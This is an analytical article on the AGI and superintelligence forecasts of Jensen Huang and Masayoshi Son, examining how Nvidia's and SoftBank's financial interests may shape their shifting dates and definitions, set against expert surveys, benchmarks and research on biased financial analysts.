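# Jensen Huang, Masayoshi Son and Mustafa Suleyman on when AGI will arrive

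## What the three executives sell and how that can affect a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far surpasses them. There is no agreed test for either, and estimates of when they will arrive range from 2027 into the next century. Three of the most widely quoted forecasters are business executives: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. What people believe about the date affects how well each executive's business does.

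Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and is its chief executive. The company designs the processors on which developers train and run most large AI models. Huang's forecasts reach the customers who decide how many chips to order, the shareholders, and the officials who decide which countries may buy the best chips. Son founded SoftBank in Japan in 1981. It buys stakes in technology companies, partly with borrowed money, and profits when those stakes rise in value, so Son's audience includes lenders as well as shareholders. Suleyman heads Microsoft's AI division. Microsoft sells office software, an AI assistant called Copilot, and computing power by the hour. Suleyman's audience includes businesses considering whether to pay for AI and researchers he would like to hire.

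None of the three works at a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But they are outside observers only in a loose sense. Son's SoftBank and Suleyman's employer, Microsoft, both hold large stakes in OpenAI. Suleyman also co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought, and now leads a team building Microsoft's own models. Huang comes closest to being an outsider, but his company, Nvidia, sells the labs much of their hardware.

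### One belief, several dates

A forecast of AGI has two parts, a date and a threshold. The threshold is the condition that must be met before the speaker will agree that AGI has arrived. Headlines often give the date without the threshold, even though the date can depend mostly on which threshold the speaker uses.

At the start of 2027, a hypothetical analyst rates AI at 50 points on a scale of difficulty and expects it to gain 10 points a year. She estimates that passing any professional exam takes 60 points, doing most office work takes 100, and doing every job, including plumbing, takes 230. So she expects AI to pass the exams in 2028, do most office work in 2032 and do every job in 2045. She could honestly give any of those years for the arrival of AGI, depending on which milestone she calls AGI, without changing her forecast.

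Real forecasts differ even more. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, who gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047. When the question was about "full automation of labor" instead, the median answer was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out this 69-year gap. They add that rewording the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They list eight definitions in use, including one that requires AI to do most economically valuable work and another that requires it to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until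 2045 can also both be right, because the first is predicting when such a system will exist in some company's laboratory and the second is predicting what happens afterward.

Superintelligence is no easier to define. Sarma and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, use the word for systems that substantially exceed human performance across virtually all domains. Son defines it as being 10,000 times smarter than a human, which can't be checked because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

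Executives also tend to speak in intervals ("within five years"), so comparing their forecasts requires adding each interval to the date of the statement to get an implied date. Someone who keeps saying "five years" for three years has made the implied date three years later, perhaps without noticing.

### How an interest can act on a forecast

A speaker's commercial interest is what his company stands to gain or lose if the audience believes him. It can influence his forecast without making him lie. The analyst with three dates could choose the one based on exams if she had something to sell this year, and she could defend that choice to anyone.

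The fact that an executive profits from AI isn't enough to show that he exaggerates, because a forecast that helps him with one audience may hurt him with another. A chip seller gains if customers think that much more capable AI is close and that they should order now, but may lose if the same forecast persuades legislators to restrict the chips. A software company would like its customers to expect AI that can soon do office work, but perhaps not AI so good that nobody needs office software.

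A speaker can name a date he does not believe, but outsiders can rarely show this unless he tells another audience something different or his private messages become public.

Executives can also slant the record less deliberately, and probably more often, through when they talk about AGI and which evidence they cite. An executive who brings up AGI at product launches and while raising money, but talks about something else after a disappointing quarter, will leave a one-sided record even if he meant every word. He can also always find a steep curve to cite. Sarma and colleagues describe how scores on MMLU, a well-known exam for AI models, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, and how new tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. A high score on such a test may not mean general ability, but the executive may not raise that question.

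Forecasters can also easily leave out their uncertainty. Someone who sees a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040 can truthfully say that AGI could come by 2030, and most of the audience will remember that date.

All of this assumes that the interest came before the forecast, but the forecast may well have come first, since people who expect AGI soon go to work on it and put money into it. The research group AI Impacts sorted published predictions by the forecaster's occupation. In its *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median date among predictions since 2000 is 2033 for people working specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. If only optimists enter a field, opinion inside it will be optimistic even if nobody shades their forecast. Insiders may also know more, or they may underestimate how long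 their own projects take, as people usually do. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compares these explanations and concludes that all of them would produce roughly the same curves. For Suleyman, at least, the belief looks older than the present interest, since he helped to set up DeepMind in 2010, long before Microsoft sold an AI assistant.

Sarma and colleagues give some weight to the argument that companies do not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something they disbelieve. But they see a circularity in it, because the firms that invest the most are often the ones with the boldest timelines, so neither the spending nor the forecasts independently confirm the other. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears that a rival will reach AGI first, whatever it thinks of the odds.

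So an executive's interest shows very little by itself, and a better test is whether his claim changes with that interest when the evidence has not changed. If he names a nearer date just as his company needs money, and little has happened in AI research since his last forecast, the interest is the likelier explanation. If his date moves only after new models come out, or moves in a direction that hurts his company, he more likely believes what he says. The test would miss a bias that never varies, which is possible at Nvidia because it has had chips to sell throughout. The test is also hard to apply because the field moves so fast that periods without new evidence are short.

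### What studies of biased forecasters have found

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined whether experts predict AI better than non-experts. Its database held 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year, and the two researchers compared the 62 they classed as expert with the 33 they classed as non-expert. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The two groups were so similar that Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped.

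That comparison rests on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the dataset had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority", roughly an expert's intuition without argument. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks therefore appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the mistake, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding in 2026 without the correction.

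When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by occupation, 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% fell more than 75 years ahead, compared with 13% and 50% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are very sparse. They show that people close to the work expect it to succeed sooner, but they don't show that those people are wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested for a personal interest, and this test does not depend on the faulty column. According to a popular theory, AI researchers predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. But neither they nor AI Impacts separated people who stood to make money from people who did not.

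Finance researchers have studied how a financial interest affects advice by looking at investment banks, whose analysts publish advice both on companies that pay the bank and on companies that do not. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack followed 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. The underwriter is the bank that manages the share sale, and it earns large fees from the company. In the month after the legal quiet period ended, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations on these companies than analysts at other firms did. Over the two years from the first day of trading, the shares they recommended did more than 50 percentage points worse than other analysts' picks. Lack of skill cannot explain this, since at 12 of the 14 banks, recommendations of companies that were not clients did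 better than recommendations of clients.

But perhaps the analysts believed what they wrote. Michaely and Womack consider that a bank may overrate its own clients, as parents do their children, or that a company may pick the bank that already likes it best, much as optimists may go into AI. They could not tell from share prices whether either explanation was right or the bias was deliberate. When they asked 26 finance professionals, 23 chose conflict of interest, which suggests deliberate bias but only records what those professionals believed.

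*Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) distinguishes sincere from strategic optimism by comparing analysts' stock recommendations with their earnings forecasts. Small investors tend to take recommendations at face value, while company managers like earnings forecasts low enough to beat. A sincere optimist should therefore be high on both, while a strategic analyst will recommend the shares but keep the earnings forecast modest. In data from 1994 to 2002, analysts whose banks had underwritten the company followed the strategic pattern, issuing lower forecasts when their recommendations were more favorable. Analysts without such ties did not show this pattern on average, although by the paper's measures at least 44% of them also distorted strategically.

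The same reasoning applies to Huang, Son and Suleyman if we replace the two publications with what each man tells different audiences at about the same time. The evidence will be much weaker, because Malmendier and Shanthikumar had some 2,500 securities and earnings figures to check the forecasts against, while each executive has made a limited number of datable statements, most of them about events that have not happened yet. The method can also miss distortion, since, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar say of their own version, an analyst whose two messages agree may still be distorting both.

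### Two outside forecasts

Two forecasts from 2026 are useful yardsticks for the executives' dates, and they disagree badly with each other.

The slower one comes from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on shorter-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The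 superforecasters' median was 2047.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such a system could automate all white-collar work. The update also forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

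Differences in definition explain little of this gap. Lifland and colleagues require more ability from AI than the panel does, yet expect it to reach that level about two decades sooner. The panel's conditions about price and commercial release might add a few years, but hardly twenty. Timing matters more, because the panel answered between April 20 and May 11, before the estimate that most changed Lifland and colleagues' forecast. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The panel already seemed to be underestimating near-term progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

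That favors the faster forecast, but less than it might seem. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the odds of such an acceleration by November below 4%, and a forecast that has just changed this much could change again. The forecasters also want AI companies to pause or slow down, and a near date helps that case, so they too have an interest in the forecast, though not a commercial one.

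## Jensen Huang: a date that depends on the definition

At an economic forum at Stanford University on March 1, 2024, Jensen Huang took a question about how soon computers would be able to think like humans. BusinessLIVE published the Reuters report of his answer under the headline *Nvidia CEO backs computers to think like humans in five years* (2024), which simplified what he said.

Huang said that when AGI will arrive largely depends on how you define it. If it means passing human tests, he thought it was close. He imagined giving the people who build AI a list of "every single test that you can possibly imagine", and guessed that within five years "we'll do well on every single one". AI could already pass the bar exam. It still struggled with specialized medical tests such as gastroenterology, but he expected it to pass those within five years.

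Huang also said, though the headline left it out, that AGI may be much further away under other definitions, because scientists still disagree about how to describe the way human minds work. That makes it "hard to achieve as an engineer", since engineers need a defined goal. SIEPR's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2024), the account by the Stanford institute that hosted the forum, matches the Reuters report. It says Huang wasn't sure that AI would be able to mimic the human mind, and quotes him as saying that for true AGI "you need to know what the definition of success is".

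The implied date of March 2029 therefore applies only to passing the tests. Huang gave no date for a machine that thinks like a person, which is what the questioner had asked about. The Reuters reporters included the condition, and even the shorter version in The Japan Times says "by some definitions" in its first sentence.

He had given much the same answer before. According to the blog Find Way's *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI says a lot* (2026), he told the New York Times DealBook Summit in 2023 that within five years software would pass tests approximating normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level. Maruccia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence* reports that he gave a similar answer at Nvidia's conference later in March 2024, where he asked for an agreed set of tests and suggested bar exams, logic puzzles, economics tests and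 pre-med exams. An AI that did "eight percent better than most people" could count as AGI, though he gave no scale for that figure. He again declined to say when, or whether, human-like reasoning would arrive.

### What he said in 2026

Two years later Huang started to say that AGI was already here. He first said so in March 2026, using a definition from Lex Fridman. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman recalled Huang's point that the timeline depends on the definition, then offered one he called perhaps "ridiculous". The AI would be able to do essentially Huang's job, which meant starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman asked if that was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away.

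"I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI."

When Fridman asked whether an AI could run such a company, Huang said only that it was "possible" and narrowed the task, saying, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an AI agent creating a little app that a few billion people use for 50 cents before the business folds. That would bring in more than a billion dollars, but it drops the requirement to run a successful company. A minute later Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", so by his own account AI could not do his job, which was the starting point of Fridman's definition.

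Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, points out that few researchers would accept Fridman's definition, which leaves out many human abilities. He compares it with a framework by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others that scores AI against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, scored 57%.

Huang next discussed AGI on August 26, 2026, during Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). An analyst noted that OpenAI had talked of reaching AGI by the end of the year, and asked how AGI and recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors) would affect demand for chips. Huang said demand would "inflect further", mostly because companies would run large numbers of AI agents around the clock. He then said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", and called such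 milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He said what mattered was that AI was doing useful work at a profit and that more computing power would bring more profit. On September 1, a TechRadar opinion column presented a distorted version of this answer under the headline *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter*.

So he did dismiss the milestone, but right after saying that AI had passed it for many tasks. The qualifier "for many tasks" makes the claim weaker than the one in March. It also removes most of what "general" means, since a calculator is better than people at some tasks.

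On September 6, eleven days after the call, Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived", congratulating OpenAI on its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*, gives the full text. It starts with the hardware, more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and ends with 400,000 more that are "coming online next". According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, he had deleted an earlier version that put the first number at 300,000. He corrected the chip count, but he gave no test or threshold for AGI in the post. (Roytburg also has Huang defining AGI himself in March as creating a billion-dollar company. The transcript shows that the definition was Fridman's.)

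He redefined the term again later that month at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026) reports that a host asked whether the AGI moment had come, and Huang agreed that it had. He said that he needs a self-driving car to drive, not to make him an omelet, and that within that narrow field it is superintelligent, with a tenth of the accidents that human drivers have. This describes narrow AI, which researchers coined the term AGI to exclude, though it may be a sensible way to judge a car.

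Huang's definition of AGI kept changing, so his statements don't amount to a single forecast that moved from 2029 to 2026. In 2024 the threshold was passing a list of tests. In March 2026 it was creating a short-lived company, and in August it was "many tasks". He gave no threshold on September 6, and by the middle of that month it was skill in a single field. Only the 2024 definition is specific enough to check.

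### The 2024 claim against today's tests

Huang's prediction runs until March 2029, and AI is well ahead of that schedule on difficult exams. In July 2026 AFP reported, in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. A perfect score doesn't prove that AI would pass a gastroenterology exam, but the olympiad is a much harder test of reasoning than the logic puzzles Huang suggested in 2024.

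AI models have also improved quickly at puzzles designed to defeat them. In ARC-AGI-3, the player enters an unfamiliar interactive environment and must work out both the goal and how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. That month, Huang told Fridman that AGI had been achieved. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. The foundation verified the 100% result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

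The most awkward result for Huang comes from a test of questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026 by Kelly and colleagues at Google, contains 544 such questions, developed from ones that at least one AI model had already gotten wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when models got credit only for being right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, which could matter in a field like gastroenterology, where doctors read images.

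Whether AI has "done well" on these tests depends on the pass mark, and Huang never set one at Stanford. A score of 86% is good on an ordinary exam but poor on questions that people find easy. Weeks later he mentioned "eight percent better than most people", which would be impossible on a test where most people get nearly everything right.

He also didn't say who draws up the list of tests or when it closes. If it closed in March 2024, neither ARC-AGI-3 nor *Humanity's First Exam* is on it, and AI may well be close to passing everything on it. If it stays open until 2029, critics can keep adding whatever the newest models fail, which is roughly how Kelly and colleagues built theirs. SIEPR's summary of the talk describes AI passing "every test a human takes", which would include tests that aren't taken at a desk, such as a driving test or a cooking exam. Roytburg describes a ten-point list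 by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage that includes other tests one can imagine, such as writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and laughing at the right moments in a movie.

Huang also did not say that a single system has to pass every test. The results above come from different companies' systems, one of them on a special setup. "We'll do well" sounds like a prediction about the whole industry, and if so, it is fair to count these results together. But few people would call a collection of specialist systems a general intelligence.

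Huang's 2024 claim will probably come true, and early, if it is read as a forecast about the professional and academic exams he named. It can't come true if taken literally, because someone can always imagine another test. The first reading is the natural one, and the forecast has held up well given that AI still struggled with specialist medical exams when he made it. But it is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do most jobs, so his date isn't comparable with the expert panel's 2050 or the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which concern much broader abilities.

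### What Nvidia has at stake

Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, was $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier. About 93% of it came from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). (These were the first results after Huang stepped down as chief executive. The board reinstated him on November 23, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*.)

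Nvidia also invests in its own customers. On the August call its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company had put nearly $50 billion into frontier labs, whose need for computing power was growing faster than their balance sheets could support. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia estimates that it could bring in $25 billion per gigawatt from its Blackwell generation and $40 billion from the newer Vera Rubin, so 12 gigawatts would be worth between $300 billion and $480 billion. Kress expected the labs that Nvidia supports with its own balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of its business next year.

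Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia funds companies that then spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Kress acknowledged the criticism on the call and replied that the labs' customers are real and that Nvidia could redeploy the equipment elsewhere if a lab failed. Redeployment protects Nvidia if one lab fails, but much less if demand for AI as a whole falls. By November the company had put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year before, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*. An analyst she cites calls Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown, since it could lose sales while its investments fell in value.

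### Is he just selling chips?

Many people suspected in September that Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Marcus asked whether he did. TechSpot made the accusation in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and TechRadar wondered in *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* whether he was "The CEO who cried AGI".

The charge doesn't fit the Stanford answer well. Huang added that AGI might be much further off, which a salesman trying to frighten customers into ordering would be unlikely to say. When asked at the same event how many more chip factories the AI industry would need, he said it would need more, but that better chips and algorithms would hold the number down. Although this also advertised Nvidia's chips, which he said would improve computing a million times over in ten years, he passed up an easy chance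 to talk up demand.

The March interview is harder to judge. Fridman chose the threshold, and Huang undercut his own claim within minutes. But he could have said "not yet", and Kahn thinks he must have known what headlines "we've achieved AGI" would produce.

On the earnings call, an analyst invited Huang to tell investors that AGI would increase demand, and he called the milestone senseless. Even that answer can benefit a chip seller. If AGI is coming, customers should order chips now. If it has arrived, they need chips to run it, and if it doesn't matter, they should buy chips for the profitable work AI already does. The accusation that Huang says whatever sells chips would fit any of these answers, so it doesn't help much in judging them.

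The September post is different, because Huang changed his position in eleven days and the change suited Nvidia. In between, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, had welcomed people to "the AGI era", so Huang was partly joining in a customer's celebration. But a better model doesn't make a senseless milestone meaningful. Huang had already declared AGI in March on the strength of weaker models, and the September post added only a count of Nvidia's chips.

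Even here, "selling chips" may not be quite the right description. Nvidia already had more orders than it could fill. On the August call, it forecast growth of about 70% for the next fiscal year because it could not get enough supply, although its customers' plans pointed to 100%. It needed investors and lenders to keep funding the labs. It had just announced partnerships with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for the labs' infrastructure, and Huang had said on the call that two of the labs Nvidia had invested in would probably go public soon. Calling OpenAI's model AGI helps attract that funding more than it helps sell next quarter's chips. This doesn't prove that Huang had financing in mind when he wrote the post.

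Share prices don't settle the question, partly because the market's reaction doesn't show what Huang hoped for. On the first trading day after the post, Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, attributed the gains at such companies to the quality of Astra.

A better sign of bias is how he treats other people's forecasts. At the All-In Summit he called predictions of an AI catastrophe made up and irresponsible, saying they had no basis in science. He also listed failed predictions about jobs, including the one that AI would replace radiologists. Some of that criticism is fair, but days earlier he had announced the arrival of AGI without naming any test for it. He was asking for much stronger evidence from people whose forecasts could lead governments to restrict AI, and with it Nvidia's chip sales.

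## Masayoshi Son: from thirty years to two

Masayoshi Son usually gives both a date and a threshold, so his forecasts are easier to compare than Huang's. In 2017 he expected computers to be far smarter than people within 30 years, and by June 2026 he expected superintelligence within two. About nine years passed between the two forecasts, so his deadline moved about 19 years earlier, from 2047 to 2028.

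| Occasion | What would arrive | Interval | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017, trade fair in Barcelona | Computers smarter than people, one chip with an IQ of 10,000 | Within 30 years | 2047 |
| October 2023, SoftBank's conference in Tokyo | AGI, ten times all human intelligence combined | Within 10 years | 2033 |
| Same speech | Superintelligence, 10,000 times human intelligence | 20 years | 2043 |
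| June 2024, shareholder meeting | AGI, one to ten times as smart as a human | 3 to 5 years | 2027–2029 |
| Same meeting | Superintelligence, 10,000 times as smart as a human | 10 years | 2034 |
| October 3, 2024, forum for business customers | AGI | 2 to 3 years | 2026–2027 |
| October 29, 2024, conference in Riyadh | Superintelligence, 10,000 times a human brain | "By 2035" | 2035 |
| February 2025, product launch in Tokyo | AGI | "Much sooner" than 2 years | Well before February 2027 |
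| June 2026, CNBC interview | Superintelligence, "exponentially smarter than all of us" | Within 2 years | 2028 |

### Ten thousand times what?

Son sharply lowered his threshold for AGI between 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 he said that AGI would be ten times more intelligent than all human beings put together, according to Bridge in *SoftBank CEO Son says artificial general intelligence will come within 10 years*. Taylor (2023) reported in *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* that he expected that level by 2030. Eight months later, AGI only had to be one to ten times as smart as a human, according to Quartz. By the end of October 2024 he was equating it with a single human brain, according to Longport's summary of a CNN interview. His AGI date moved about five years closer in the first eight months, but much of that may be due to the lower threshold.

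The 2023 thresholds also make little sense together. If intelligence could be added up, ten times that of eight billion people would be far more than 10,000 times one person's. AGI would then be smarter than the superintelligence due ten years later. Perhaps Son meant 10,000 times all of humanity, but then he also lowered his threshold for superintelligence in 2024.

Son first used the number 10,000 as an IQ score. In Barcelona in 2017, he predicted a chip with an IQ of 10,000 (The Japan Times, 2017). Total Telecom (2017) reports that he expected a processor to have more transistors than the brain has neurons by 2018, and 30 times more within 30 years. He then compared the average person's IQ of 100 with a computer's 10,000, but no known rule converts 30 times the parts into 100 times the IQ. By 2023 he was using 10,000 as a multiple of human intelligence, which sounds like the same claim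 but is 100 times larger.

Neither version measures anything. An IQ score shows where someone ranks among other people, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average, and there aren't nearly enough people to calibrate a scale that far. A person with an IQ of 140 also isn't twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Speed can be measured, but it doesn't show whether the thinking is correct. A machine that did a year of nonstop human thinking in an hour, almost 9,000 times faster than a person, could still get everything wrong.

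Son has since emphasized the number less. His June 2025 letter to SoftBank Group investors, *It all began with a photo*, defined superintelligence only as AI that surpasses the human brain. A year later he required it to "far surpass" human intelligence and to be guided by wisdom, which is even harder to test.

Son's February 2025 forecast is the vaguest about what would count as AGI. He said AGI would arrive much sooner than two years and that large Japanese corporations would get it first, according to Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025). heise online's *Softbank CEO cooperates with OpenAI and believes in AGI soon* suggests that he may have adopted the definition of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was there with him. The two years are almost over. People who agree with Huang that AGI has arrived can say the forecast came true, but Son gave no test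 that would settle the matter.

### The private forecast

In early June 2026 Son told CNBC that superintelligence was "coming in the next two years". In 2024 he had publicly predicted ten years, but he now said he had been deliberately cautious. "I thought it was coming in four years instead of 10," he said, as Quartz (2026) reported. Four years from 2024 and two years from 2026 both give 2028, so by his own account his real forecast had not changed, although his public one had become about six years earlier.

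Son's account can't be checked, because he offered no note or message from 2024. People easily convince themselves that they always expected what they believe now. The account also fits badly with two things he said in 2024.

That June, he told shareholders to expect AGI between 2027 and 2029. If he privately expected superintelligence in 2028, he thought a machine 10,000 times smarter than a human would appear at about the same time as one that matched a human. He might also have been keeping his real AGI date private, or he might have expected superintelligence to follow AGI within months.

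The other problem is electricity. In the CNN interview that October, Son said that superintelligence would require 400 gigawatts of power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion, and that even this might be too low. A constant 400 gigawatts would equal most of the electricity the United States uses. The two giant data centers SoftBank announced in the first half of 2026, in Ohio and France, are planned to total 15 gigawatts. If Son believed in both the 400 gigawatts and the four years, he expected an enormous amount of construction by 2028. If he has since decided that superintelligence needs far less power, or now uses the word for a lesser system, he has changed more than the date he gives publicly.

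It is also unclear what Son learned in 2026. He told CNBC he had heard from Altman and OpenAI's engineers that an AI model was designing a future one, and he presented this as a sign that superintelligence was close. But if he expected superintelligence in 2028 both before and after hearing this, the news at most made him more confident in that date.

Son was less specific with shareholders that month. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, a letter dated June 24, Son (2026) wrote of "bringing ASI to life" in his 70s. He turns 70 in 2027, so that covers any year until 2037. Malmendier and Shanthikumar identified biased analysts by comparing what they told different audiences, and Son gave the bolder date on television and the safer one in a document that investors keep. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the letter describes an ambition for SoftBank and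 may not be a forecast. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said at the shareholder meeting that the next few years would matter far more to the AI race than what happens in a decade. That remark fits 2028 better than a later date.

### Is AI designing AI?

Son bases his 2028 prediction on recursive self-improvement, in which one model designs the next, that model designs a better one, and human engineers can no longer keep up. When Quartz asked OpenAI about this, a spokesperson would not discuss unreleased models but pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, which the company had called its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Early versions had helped to diagnose problems in the model's training, manage its deployment and evaluate test results. These tasks are a real help in building a model, but an AI can do all of them while people still decide on the design.

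Anthropic gave a similar account of its own work at about the same time. Quartz also reported that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. But Anthropic said it had no system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

OpenAI published better measurements five months after the interview, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 23% in March and 46% in October. Son spoke between those dates, so the agents were probably still failing at more than half of such tasks. The October rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A system with that record could contribute a great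 deal to its successor's design, but it could hardly be doing the whole job alone.

The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is stronger. METR, the evaluator whose estimate persuaded Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecast, had access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check that, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also covers a different company from the one Son was talking about. Still, Son was right about the direction, and he said so before these figures were public.

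His final step, to something "exponentially smarter than all of us", depends on how much each generation speeds up the next. Suppose a model takes 12 months to build its successor, and each later model takes half as long as the one before. The total never exceeds 24 months, so progress would explode within two years. But if each successor is harder to design than the last, or its experiments have to wait for chips, the pace may rise once and then level off. METR's estimate doesn't show which is happening. If progress stayed at twice the old rate, the two years to June 2028 would produce about as much progress as four years did before.

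OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months before Son's two years are up. For superintelligence to arrive on his date, OpenAI would have to meet that goal early, or the automated researcher would have to improve itself extremely fast. Mid-2028 is a defensible date for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and Lifland and colleagues think such AI could well arrive even sooner. But Son's argument doesn't support a 10,000-fold advantage over humans by then, on any measure.

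### How the forecast helps SoftBank borrow

SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI by October 2026 and owned about 13% of it, according to Constantin's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (2026). The last $10 billion came from the largest sale on record of high-yield, or junk, corporate bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. SoftBank had also arranged a $40 billion short-term loan, called a bridge loan, which it has to repay or replace by March 2027. It had drawn half of that by July, according to the finance chief's report, SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*.

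The amount SoftBank can borrow depends on what its investments are worth. Its policy is to keep net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times. If the holdings are worth 100 and net debt is 20, SoftBank could borrow and invest about 7 more before reaching the limit. If the holdings instead rose to 125, it could borrow and invest 15 more. If they fell to 80, it would already be at the limit and might have to sell something.

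OpenAI has no public share price, so its value depends heavily on what investors in its latest funding round believed about its future. IFR reported in February 2026 that SoftBank's debt ratio had almost tripled in 18 months, to 20.6%, and that raising its valuation of the OpenAI stake had eased the pressure. By the end of March the ratio was 17.0%, after a quarter in which gains on OpenAI drove SoftBank's profit, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank's finance chief wrote that the company might eventually borrow against its OpenAI shares. So Son gains if lenders and investors believe, while SoftBank is refinancing, that OpenAI will build superintelligence soon, even if it takes longer than two years.

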